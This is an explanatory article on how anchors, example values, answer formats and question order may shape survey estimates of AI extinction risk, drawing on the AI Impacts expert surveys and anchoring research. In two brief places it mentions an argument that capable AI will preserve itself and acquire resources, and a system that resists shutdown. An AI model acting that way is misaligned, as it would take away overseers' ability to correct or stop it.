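# Anchoring, example values and question order in surveys of AI catastrophe risk

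## What are anchoring and question-order effects, and how are people asked about AI catastrophe?

Anchoring and question-order effects are changes in a survey answer caused by the numbers and questions a person has just encountered. These effects could be large in surveys about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. They typed their answers into an empty box, and the median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers later asked the audience at a public event at Harvard University almost the same question, but gave them a row of ranges to choose from. The median answer fell in the range from 40% to 60%.

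Nobody knows how much of that gap the ranges caused. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists them as one likely cause among several: the audience had chosen to attend, it differed from the researchers in other ways, its question included an extra qualifier, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. Isolating the effect of the ranges would require randomly assigning both forms within one group. Few experiments of this kind have been done on AI risk, and for much of this subject the best evidence comes from questions about other topics.

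### The basic terms

An *anchor* is a number that a person encounters before or while making an estimate, and that shifts the estimate towards it. For example, if someone would have put the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, but writes 8% after reading that researchers put it at 5%, the 5% is an anchor. An *example value* is a number or reference event that the question includes as an illustration. In an experiment described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Karger and colleagues told people about the 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning before asking them for the chance of extinction.

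*Answer options* are the ranges, list, slider or empty box that respondents use to answer. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has both ranges and boxes. Respondents judged an argument about runaway technological progress by ticking one of five ranges, from 0–20% up to 81–100%, and typed their probability of extinction into a box. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% can type that into a box, but with those five ranges would have to tick the same one as someone who puts it at 15%. Ranges can also supply anchors, since they show respondents numbers that an empty box does not. Whether boxes, sliders and buttons yield different probabilities has to be tested by experiment.

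A *question-order effect* is a change in the answer to one question caused by the questions before it. Psychologists call the effect *assimilation* when the answer moves towards what the earlier question brought to mind, and *contrast* when it moves away. In a hypothetical survey, a respondent who has just rated how much AI-made viruses worry him might raise his estimate of extinction risk because he is still thinking about them, which would be assimilation. He might instead lower it because extinction seems far-fetched beside the more familiar danger, which would be contrast.

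A *randomised variant* is a version of a question given to a randomly chosen part of the sample, so any difference in answers beyond chance must come from the version. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used such variants in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) to look for effects of wording. Half of their 2023 respondents estimated the probability that machines would outdo humans at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups were asked about the same event, but the 50% point was 34 years away in the group given fixed years and 17 years away in the group given fixed probabilities. The question was about timing, not catastrophe, but the result clearly shows that a question's form can change AI researchers' answers substantially. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the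 printed numbers worked as anchors or the two tasks called for different reasoning.

### When the wording changes the event

Not every difference between two versions is a bias. Let $E$ be the event that AI causes human extinction or an equally severe and lasting loss of human power, at any time and by any route. Then

$$P(E \text{ within 100 years}) \le P(E), \qquad P(E \text{ through loss of control over AI}) \le P(E),$$

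because a part of an event cannot be more probable than the whole. A group that receives the 100-year version and gives a lower figure may simply be answering it correctly. Anchoring is a different matter. There the event stays put and only an uninformative or incidental number changes, so a consistent person would have no reason to answer differently.

A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, yet in 2023 the version restricted to loss of control had a median of 10%, against 5% for the general version. The difference between the events therefore cannot explain the higher median. The explanation may be the vividness of the named cause, differences between the people who happened to get each version, or something else.

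Real surveys often mix the two kinds of change. The Harvard question included the word "unimpeded" and the researchers' question did not, so the two may have described different events as well as offering different answer options. In a better-known example, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but the 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

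*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this gap as evidence of framing effects, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The review quotes a definition of HLMI as doing "most human professions" as well as a typical human. That is a less demanding definition than the one Grace and colleagues used, and under it HLMI and full automation would plainly be different events. Grace and colleagues do not settle on a cause for the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the people asked about full automation had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers would be automated. The different event, the different assumption and the question order could each have contributed, and the survey design cannot separate their effects.

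### The questions AI Impacts asks

Most published figures on AI researchers' views about extinction come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and the 2023 round had 2,778. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the newest round, gives 1,580 respondents after data cleaning. AI Impacts collected those responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Two of the survey's questions matter most for anchoring and question-order effects.

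In the *five-outcome question*, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In the printed 2022 form, each of the five boxes shows a 0, with a total underneath.

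The *direct extinction question* has a single box and no assumption about HLMI. It exists in three variants:

- The general variant concerns the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The control variant names a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and keeps the outcome the same.
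- The 100-year variant is the general one with the limit "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) introduced it.

In 2023, about half of the respondents got the general variant (1,321 answers) and about a quarter got each of the other two (661 and 655). Every respondent who finished the survey was therefore asked about the outcome twice, once as the last of five labels and once in a separate question. The Harvard survey later reused the general wording, as did *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the question to 241 language models.

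The positions of the questions differed slightly between years. In the 2022 form, the five-outcome question is part 3 of 7, after the questions about when HLMI will arrive and about runaway progress. The direct question comes between part 6, on AI safety, and part 7, on the respondent's background. Part 6 includes a question about how much society should prioritise safety research, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system will seek to preserve itself and acquire resources. Respondents could therefore read an argument that AI is dangerous shortly before giving a probability of extinction.

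AI Impacts changed the order somewhat in 2023. It explains that extinction first came up on the third page, as the example in the five-outcome question, and that the direct question again came at the end. Half of the respondents had gone through a list of dangers such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control before they saw the word "extinction". Anyone who reached the direct question had already typed a percentage next to "extremely bad", which could serve as an anchor.

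The two questions are similar but cover different sets of outcomes. "Extremely bad" could include outcomes that leave humanity in charge of its future, while the direct question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear which outcomes respondents have in mind, and that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

### Why these probabilities are open to influence

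Forecasts of extinction from AI can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has records of thousands of earlier days to draw on and learns by the next evening whether it rained. Over a few years, she can find out whether it rains on about 30% of the days she gives that chance. Extinction from AI has never happened, so there is no frequency to look up, and Portfolio rightly warns readers not to treat the survey's percentages as measured rates. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity died out, and its survival to 2100 would be consistent with both a 5% forecast and a 0.01% forecast.

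Expertise in AI is of limited help in answering these questions. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that no established method exists for making such judgments well. The survey also does not encourage long calculation. In 2022 the team asked respondents for their "current best guesses", and it put the median time for the whole 2023 questionnaire at 16 minutes.

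It is harder to establish how many people arrive with a figure in mind, because AI Impacts did not ask. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but 1,113 people said either "a lot" or "a great deal", and the form defines "a lot" as having thought enough to have views of one's own. Even a researcher who has views, and is sure that the danger is real and small, may have no reason to prefer 2% to 6%, so a number on the page can determine which one they give.

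The spread of answers is consistent with this. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania cites December 2024 answers in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or below, half gave 10% or below, and a quarter gave 25% or above. A respondent who looks to the field for guidance will therefore find support for almost any figure. Wide disagreement does not prove that individual answers are weakly held, though, since people can hold opposite views firmly.

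A stronger worry is that people unused to small probabilities write 5% when they mean something thousands of times smaller, because a box for percentages makes them think of whole numbers. AI Impacts answers that a person who believes 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1. It would also be odd, on this theory, for so many others to write 10% or 50%. This reply seems right if respondents have a figure in mind and enter it wrongly, but it is less convincing if they have no figure in mind and would have found both 5% and 0.5% reasonable ways to write "unlikely, but not absurd".

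### What a median leaves out

Reports on these surveys usually lead with the median, the middle answer when all are ranked, because a few very high answers can pull the mean far above what most people said. If five respondents answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.6%. In the 2023 survey, the general variant had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Because the median is so robust, it also fails to reflect much of the effect an anchor could have. If the two highest of the five respondents lower their answers to 10% and 30%, the mean falls to 9.6% and the median does not change. Similarly, Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

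A comparison within 2023 makes the point again, with figures from AI Impacts for the five-outcome question:

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| Sum | 100% | 75% |

Each respondent's five numbers had to add up to 100%, and so do the means. The medians add up to 75%, because the middle answer for each row comes from a different person. Together, the medians don't match any one respondent's view. The bottom row of outcomes and the general extinction question both have a median of 5%, but their means are 9% and 16.2% respectively. Both questions went to the same survey population, and the difference in means comes from the people who gave large probabilities.

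Medians can also exaggerate small shifts in people's answers. Between 2023 and 2024 the median for the general variant doubled, from 5% to 10%, while Portfolio gives a 2024 mean of 18.3%, only about two points higher than the year before. This can happen because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general variant answered 10% or more and at least half answered 5% or less, so at most about 3% answered in between. If a few more respondents in a hundred choose 10% instead of 5%, the median moves from 5% to 10%. An anchor that had this small effect would double the median, while one that lowered every answer of 60% to 20% would not change it.

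## Why does a number seen beforehand pull an estimate?

The best-known demonstration of anchoring used a plainly random number. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, then asked them to estimate the percentage. Participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%, as Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* reports. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

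Most later experiments have kept the two steps. Participants first answer a comparison question ("higher or lower than this?"), which makes sure they consider the anchor, and then give an estimate in response to an open question.

People can also produce their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The right answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, so those who began with 8 × 7 started from a larger number.

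A similar pull can affect estimates of the probability of a compound event. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (50%). Most also preferred the 50% bet to betting on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%). Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little.

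If that is right, the bias could make an AI forecast too high or too low. Someone who thinks a catastrophe requires five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, should arrive at $0.8^5$, or 33%, but may stay too close to 80%. Someone who sees ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, should arrive at $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18%, but may stay too close to 2%.

### Measuring the effect

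The two medians from the wheel experiment do not show what people would have answered without a wheel. To measure this kind of baseline, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), included a third group, the *calibration group*, which estimated each quantity without seeing an anchor. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers as the low and high anchors for the other participants. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, according to *What have I just done?*, a later study of anchoring and memory.

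Researchers can also use the calibration group to measure an anchor's effect, by finding where an anchored answer would have ranked among the unanchored ones. In the December 2024 answers that Hanania cites, the median was 10% and the upper quartile was 25%. If a high anchor raised another group's median to 25%, its typical member would have moved from the 50th to the 75th percentile of those answers.

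The *anchoring index* compares the difference between two anchored groups with the difference between their anchors. If $a_L$ and $a_H$ are the low and high anchors, and $M_L$ and $M_H$ are the median estimates of the groups that saw them, the index is

$$A = \frac{M_H - M_L}{a_H - a_L}.$$

It is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors. Suppose we ask one group of AI researchers whether the probability of extinction from AI is above or below 1%, and another whether it is above or below 50%. The first group's median estimate is then 5% and the second's is 20%. In this invented example,

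$$A = \frac{20 - 5}{50 - 1} = 0.31.$$

We could instead measure distances in ratios, by taking logarithms first:

$$A_{\log} = \frac{\log 20 - \log 5}{\log 50 - \log 1} = \frac{\log 4}{\log 50} = 0.35.$$

The two results are close here, but they can be far apart when the probabilities are small. If the anchors are 0.01% and 10%, and the medians are 0.1% and 1%, one group's median is ten times the other's. The logarithmic index is then 0.33, but the plain index is 0.9/9.99, or 0.09, which looks like a weak effect. For extinction, a change from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the expected loss by ten, but it counts the same in the plain index as a change from 50% to 50.9%.

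Zero has no logarithm, so the index can't be calculated on a log scale if the low group's median is 0. Percentiles avoid the choice of scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the answers. But like medians, they can exaggerate small shifts when answers cluster on round numbers, as they do in ESPAI.

### Stopping at the first plausible number

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich's later account, a person checks whether the anchor is plausible and, if it is not, keeps adjusting until they reach a number that seems acceptable. Since a range of numbers is usually acceptable, people stop near the end of the range closest to the anchor.

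A researcher might find any probability of AI catastrophe between 2% and 30% plausible. If she starts from 0.01%, she works her way up and stops at around 2%, whereas if she starts from 90%, she works her way down and stops at around 30%. A colleague who finds only 4% to 6% plausible will give nearly the same answer from either starting point, so anchors should most influence people with the vaguest views.

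The best evidence for this process comes from anchors that people supply themselves. Many people asked for the freezing point of vodka start at 0°C, which they know is too high, and adjust downward. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2001), participants talked through their reasoning and described adjusting only when the anchor was their own. In further experiments, participants nodded or shook their heads as they answered. Nodding should make people readier to accept a value, and those who nodded stayed closer to their own anchors. Epley and Gilovich's later paper, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), concluded that people adjust too little because they stop once they reach a plausible value.

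A respondent may have an anchor even when a question prints no number and leaves an empty box for the answer. She could start from 0% because AI has never wiped out humanity, or from 50% because she has no idea. Tversky and Kahneman saw signs that people start from even odds. They asked one group to name a value for each of 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the truth had a 90% chance of falling on one side of it. Another group saw the first group's typical values and estimated the odds that the truth fell on that side. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, much closer to even. The values shown to the second group could also have served as anchors, so we can't be sure that starting from even odds caused the result.

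Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson argue in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010) that people also adjust from anchors that an experimenter provides, but that researchers had missed this because participants often do not know which way to adjust. Someone who starts from 0°C knows that vodka freezes at a lower temperature, but someone asked whether extinction is more or less likely than 10% may not know whether to go up or down.

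The theory has two serious problems. The first is that anchors also work when they are plausible. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), point to an experiment on a house with a listing price of $74,900. Anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 shifted people's estimates, although any of these prices would have been reasonable and nobody needed to adjust. Many AI researchers would likewise find both 5% and 10% plausible, and the theory doesn't explain why those two anchors should lead to different answers.

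The other problem is that time pressure does not seem to strengthen the effect of an anchor. If people move away from the anchor step by step, those who have to hurry should end up closer to it, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing either half or twice the true length. Estimates were on average 1,567 km higher with the high anchors, but the anchors had no significantly greater influence on people with a two-minute limit. That study is a weak test by itself, because the people with the limit did not report feeling more hurried, although they answered in about half the time. The other three studies used different tasks and time limits and had similar results.

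People may also be reluctant to make a change that feels drastic. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes this explanation, which would apply even when someone has plenty of time. A respondent who has just considered 0.01% might avoid answering 10% because it is a thousand times higher, regardless of how plausible she finds it as a forecast.

### Recalling facts that fit the anchor

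Strack and Mussweiler attribute the pull to the comparison question. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, a person might picture a river that long and compare it with the north–south extent of the United States. If the question says 200 miles instead, thinking of Louisiana is enough to answer it. When she then estimates the river's length, the facts she has just used come to mind most easily, and they support a number near the anchor. Strack and Mussweiler call this *selective accessibility*.

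Their key experiment tested whether the number alone was enough to pull an estimate. They recruited 32 students in a university cafeteria and asked some of them whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others the same question with 25 metres. The students then estimated either its height or its width. Other students answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the high-anchor group's estimates were 1.75 standard deviations above the low-anchor group's. When the dimension changed, the difference was only 0.24 standard deviations. The number was the same in both cases, but facts about the gate's height are of little help in judging its width.

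Someone asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is above or below 50% would look for ways it could be that high. She might think of companies racing one another, or of a system that resists being shut down. Someone comparing the risk with 0.1% might think instead of earlier technologies that people feared and then learned to control. Each would then estimate the probability with those considerations fresh in mind. We could check this by asking respondents for their reasons, which should differ between the two groups.

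Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, also predict that an anchor will lose its influence if the final question itself brings to mind the same facts as the comparison with the anchor, because the comparison then adds little. The control variant of the direct extinction question already suggests a route to disaster, so a high anchor might raise answers to it less than it raises answers to the general version.

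Bahník and Strack found evidence for the prediction, but other tests have not supported selective accessibility. Harris and colleagues ran five experiments looking for its effects, four of them using a test that was supposed to be specific to the theory, and found none. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in an open-science organisation's atlas of replications, accordingly lists the original study behind that test as having failed to replicate. Röseler and colleagues go further and call the theory falsified. The Brandenburg Gate result still needs an explanation, but the study had eight students in each condition, so it is not strong evidence for any theory.

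### Using the scale differently

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor may change the number a person uses to express a belief without changing the belief itself. They call this *scale distortion*. After thinking about a small number, a person finds larger numbers bigger than she otherwise would. She therefore gives a lower weight for an object she would have called 1,000 pounds, even though she pictures it as just as heavy. In Frederick and Mochon's experiments, seeing a number changed how people used that particular scale but did not carry over to related judgments on similar scales.

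Suppose a researcher thinks extinction from AI is unlikely but a real possibility, which she would normally write as 5%. If she has just read that the chance of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000, 5% may look enormous, and 0.5% may seem a better way to express the same opinion. The lightning figure should have little effect under selective accessibility, because facts about thunderstorms do not apply to AI. If the figure instead shifts her sense of the scale, it can lower her answer despite being about lightning, because only its size matters.

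The two theories also differ on questions that don't ask for a probability, such as whether extinction from AI is more likely than extinction from a pandemic. A researcher's answer should stay the same if the anchor has shifted her sense of the probability scale, but may change if it has brought new considerations to mind.

*Anchoring without scale distortion* describes an experiment that is hard to reconcile with Frederick and Mochon's theory. After each anchor, participants answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale before making the estimate that the anchor was meant to influence. Under the theory, those values should have reset their sense of what counted as large. But the original anchors still influenced the estimates, and the number participants had considered immediately beforehand made little difference. Whichever theory is right, a dozen questions may not be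 enough to remove the effect of a number from earlier in a survey.

### Taking the number as a hint

In ordinary conversation, people mention numbers for a reason. If a doctor asks whether you drink more than ten units of alcohol a week, you will probably suspect that ten is a meaningful amount. Someone who reads "Is the probability of extinction above or below 10%?" may likewise assume that the researchers chose 10% because it is close to the truth or to what most people say.

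A simple model makes this precise. Let $m$ be the estimate a person would have given without an anchor, and suppose that she gives the anchor $a$ a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Her answer is

$$x = (1 - w)m + wa.$$

If two groups have the same $m$ and $w$ but see different anchors, their answers differ by $w(a_H - a_L)$. Dividing by the difference between the anchors gives $w$, so the anchoring index is the weight that people give to the number. In the invented example with anchors of 1% and 50%, the weight is 0.31 and the equation gives an unanchored estimate of 6.8%. If people instead average the logarithms, the weight is 0.35 and the unanchored estimate is 12.1%. We would need a calibration group to find out which version is closer to the truth, and whether the model fits at all.

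Giving the number some weight can be sensible. A member of the public who learns that the median AI researcher answered 5% has learned something about expert opinion, and can reasonably move their own estimate towards 5%. But respondents should not give weight to a number that carries no information. If an anchor influenced people only because they treated it as evidence, its influence would depend on how seriously they took its source, and would disappear once they knew the number was random.

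Anchoring still occurs when the number is presented as random. Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, and Strack and Mussweiler told their students that the anchors were random so that they would not read anything into them. Some participants may have doubted this, but a wheel of fortune seems to offer no hint about the right answer. Reading a hint into the number can add to an anchor's effect in a real survey, where numbers are usually chosen for a reason, but something else has to explain the laboratory results.

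No single theory explains every anchoring effect. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson argue that adjustment and selective accessibility are complementary, and one respondent could take a number as a hint while another stops adjusting too early. For surveys about AI, it matters most whether the anchor changes what people believe or only what they write. Under scale distortion, someone who answers 0.5% after seeing an anchor can hold the same opinion as someone who answers 5% without one. But someone who has recalled new facts or taken a hint has changed her mind, at least briefly.

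### How well the effect replicates

Anchoring itself is well established, even though its causes are uncertain. In the Many Labs project of 2014, research teams put four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to 36 samples, with more than 6,000 participants in all. The anchors moved the estimates on every question, and the effects were larger than in the original study. Röseler and colleagues used questions from the same set in one of their four studies and found clear anchoring, as they had with the rivers.

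The details have held up less well. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's 2006 experiments. One failed and the other had mixed results. In the second, people still moved towards the anchors, but warning them in advance or keeping their minds busy did not change how far they moved. Anchoring may also depend on the form of the answer. It largely or entirely vanished in the two studies where Röseler and colleagues replaced the typed estimate, one with a visual scale and the other with a choice between two options.

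The evidence is also much weaker for *incidental anchors*, numbers that are present but nobody asks the person to consider. Strack and Mussweiler mention a 1996 experiment in which copying out five pages of numbers shifted a later estimate. A 2006 study reported that even numbers shown too briefly to notice could do this when people were short of time, but Röseler and others failed to replicate it in two large preregistered attempts. Röseler and colleagues also list among the results that undermined earlier accounts of anchoring a study by Shanks and colleagues (2020) on numbers that happen to be in a shopper's surroundings.

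The evidence for anchoring is also weaker for prices. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that a random number could change how much people would pay for everyday goods. But Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a later study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that repeated the procedure and found "very weak anchoring effects", and none at all when people valued lotteries. Deciding what a box of chocolates is worth to you is different from estimating an unknown fact, however, and estimating a probability of extinction is more like estimating the length of a river.

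We should therefore worry most about numbers that a survey makes respondents use, such as a percentage inside the question or one they had to type a few minutes earlier. A page number or a progress bar showing "60% complete" is unlikely to matter much.

### One anchor, several estimates

Surveys on AI often ask for several related numbers at once, as the five-outcome question does. *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs* (Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an anchor for one item affects estimates of the others. It used a 2017 survey designed to represent Germany's voting-age population, with 3,942 respondents after data cleaning. Respondents estimated how much the government spends each year on culture, defence, public safety, education and social security.

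A control group saw no figures. Three other groups each saw the true figure for one area (€27 billion for defence, €95 billion for education or €227 billion for social security) and estimated the other four. Each group had about 1,000 people. The table shows the average estimates in billions of euros, calculated by adding each anchor's measured effect to the control group's average.

| Area | True figure | No anchor | Told defence is 27 | Told education is 95 | Told social security is 227 |
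|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 10 | 13.6 | 8.8 | 40.2 | 56.6 |
| Defence | 27 | 40.5 | – | 114.7 | 154.1 |
| Public safety | 38 | 31.8 | 20.7 | 85.3 | 117.8 |
| Education | 95 | 25.2 | 15.9 | – | 83.6 |
| Social security | 227 | 55.0 | 39.2 | 122.5 | – |

These are very large effects. People who learned the social security figure put spending on culture at more than six times the amount given by people who learned the defence figure. Every group estimated two areas, culture and public safety. A version of the anchoring index that uses averages in place of medians is 0.24 for culture and 0.49 for public safety, which makes culture look half as susceptible. If we use logarithms, culture is slightly higher, at 0.87 against 0.82. The effect on culture looked small only because the amounts were small. An effect on a 1% estimate of extinction would look small for the same reason next to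 an effect on a 30% estimate of mass unemployment.

Seeing a true figure did not reliably make people's other estimates more accurate. The education figure brought more estimates within 40% of the truth, but it also led people to badly overestimate defence and culture, and the average error rose from €76 billion to €83 billion. The social security figure raised it to €87 billion. Respondents seem to have learned that the government spends larger sums than they had thought, and to have raised their estimates even for areas where their original guess was about right.

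The results from Lergetporer and colleagues have some bearing on these theories, though the study was not designed to decide between them. Selective recall is not an obvious explanation, because people can learn little about theatres and museums from facts about pensions. A shifted scale and a reasonable inference about the size of government both fit better. The inference is especially plausible here because the anchors were real figures and respondents had little else to go on. Their average confidence in their answers was 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

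The anchors changed how respondents ranked the areas much less than they changed the amounts. Only 2.8% of the control group ranked all five areas correctly, and no anchor changed this share by as much as a percentage point. If the same is true of AI, a number in the questionnaire could raise or lower all of a respondent's probabilities while she still ranks misinformation above extinction. The comparison is limited, because government budgets can all go up together, whereas the five outcomes in ESPAI must add up to 100%, so a respondent who raises one has to lower another.

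Later in the survey, Lergetporer and colleagues asked whether the government should spend more or less on each area. Among people who received no further information, those who had learned the true figure for an area wanted less spending on it, by 0.13 to 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Their views on the other areas hardly changed, with one small exception for culture, even though their estimates for those areas had often doubled or tripled. This suggests that much of the shift was in the numbers people wrote down, not in their opinions. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, also found that anchors strongly affected estimates of risk but not the choice of treatment. A high anchor might likewise raise an AI researcher's estimate from 5% to 15% without changing their answer on how much society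 should prioritise safety research.

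## Do the answer options on offer change the probability people give?

A question can contain no numbers and still show respondents several, because the answer options are often numbers themselves. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues tested whether such options matter in *Response scales* (1985). They asked 132 adults how much television they watched each day and had them tick one of six ranges. About half of the participants got a scale that started at "up to ½ hour" and ended at "more than 2½ hours". The others got one that started at "up to 2½ hours" and ended at "more than 4½ hours". Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, give the full results:

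| Low scale | Share | High scale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

Both scales have a break at 2½ hours, so we can compare the groups there. On the low scale, 16.2% of people said they watched more than that, compared with 37.5% on the high scale. The percentages imply groups of 68 and 64 people, which is enough to show an effect but not to measure it precisely. Given sampling error alone, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 36 percentage points.

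### What respondents read into a scale

People don't remember every evening of television separately, so they have to estimate how many hours they watch. Schwarz and Hippler think they look to the answer scale for help. Respondents assume that the researcher chose the ranges knowing how much people usually watch, so they take the middle of the scale to be typical and the ends to be unusual. Someone who considers herself an average viewer will then tick a range near the middle, almost regardless of the hours printed there. Schwarz (1991) adds that people use the range they tick to compare themselves with others. A person who ticks the lowest range of the high scale may conclude that she watches less than most.

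An AI researcher has little to count when he estimates the chance of extinction, so he may take cues from the answer options. Suppose he thinks he is slightly more worried than his colleagues, so he picks the range just above the middle one. If the options are five equal ranges from 0% to 100%, he ticks 60–80%. If they are "under 0.1%", "0.1–1%", "1–5%", "5–20%" and "over 20%", he ticks 5–20%. This invented example is extreme, because most people would notice that 60% is a very high probability of extinction, but a weaker version of the same reasoning could still move answers a long way.

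Some results from AI surveys fit this account without confirming it. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer to ESPAI's question about runaway technological progress was the middle one of the five ranges, 41–60%, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median at the Harvard event also fell in a range centred on 50%. People would give these answers if they treated the middle option as the normal one, but also if they thought the outcome was about as likely as not. Only a survey that randomly assigned some respondents different ranges could distinguish between these explanations.

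Numbers can also change the meaning of the words next to them. Schwarz and Hippler describe a German survey that asked people how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose the midpoint or lower. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% did. People took "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it was next to a 0, but failure when it was next to a −5. Some ESPAI questions also pair words with numbers. In a 2023 question on whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions, "unlikely" stood for 10–40% and "very unlikely" for less than 10%. A researcher who would call a 5% chance "unlikely" has to decide whether to follow the word or the number.

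People are also more likely to say that they have no opinion if the survey offers this as an answer, according to Schwarz and Hippler. Without that option, a respondent who has no view on extinction and faces only an empty box must make up a number or skip the question. Few skip in ESPAI, where Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw a given question answered it. But offering a no-opinion option also attracts people who do have views. In one of Hippler and Schwarz's experiments, everyone who first said they had no opinion on an issue went on to answer a general question about it.

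### Boxes, sliders and buttons

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the most direct test on AI catastrophe, a poll of the American public. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Before and after reading an argument about AI risk, they estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Depending on the form, they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed one of several buttons labelled with ranges.

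People gave "substantially lower" first estimates with the buttons. Nathan Young, who helped run the poll, suggests this is because the "under 1%" and "1–5%" buttons made low probabilities more noticeable and more socially acceptable, and AI Impacts agrees. Someone typing into a box can write 0.5% but has no sign that anyone else would. A slider also makes small probabilities awkward to select, because everything under 5% takes up a twentieth of a line from 0 to 100.

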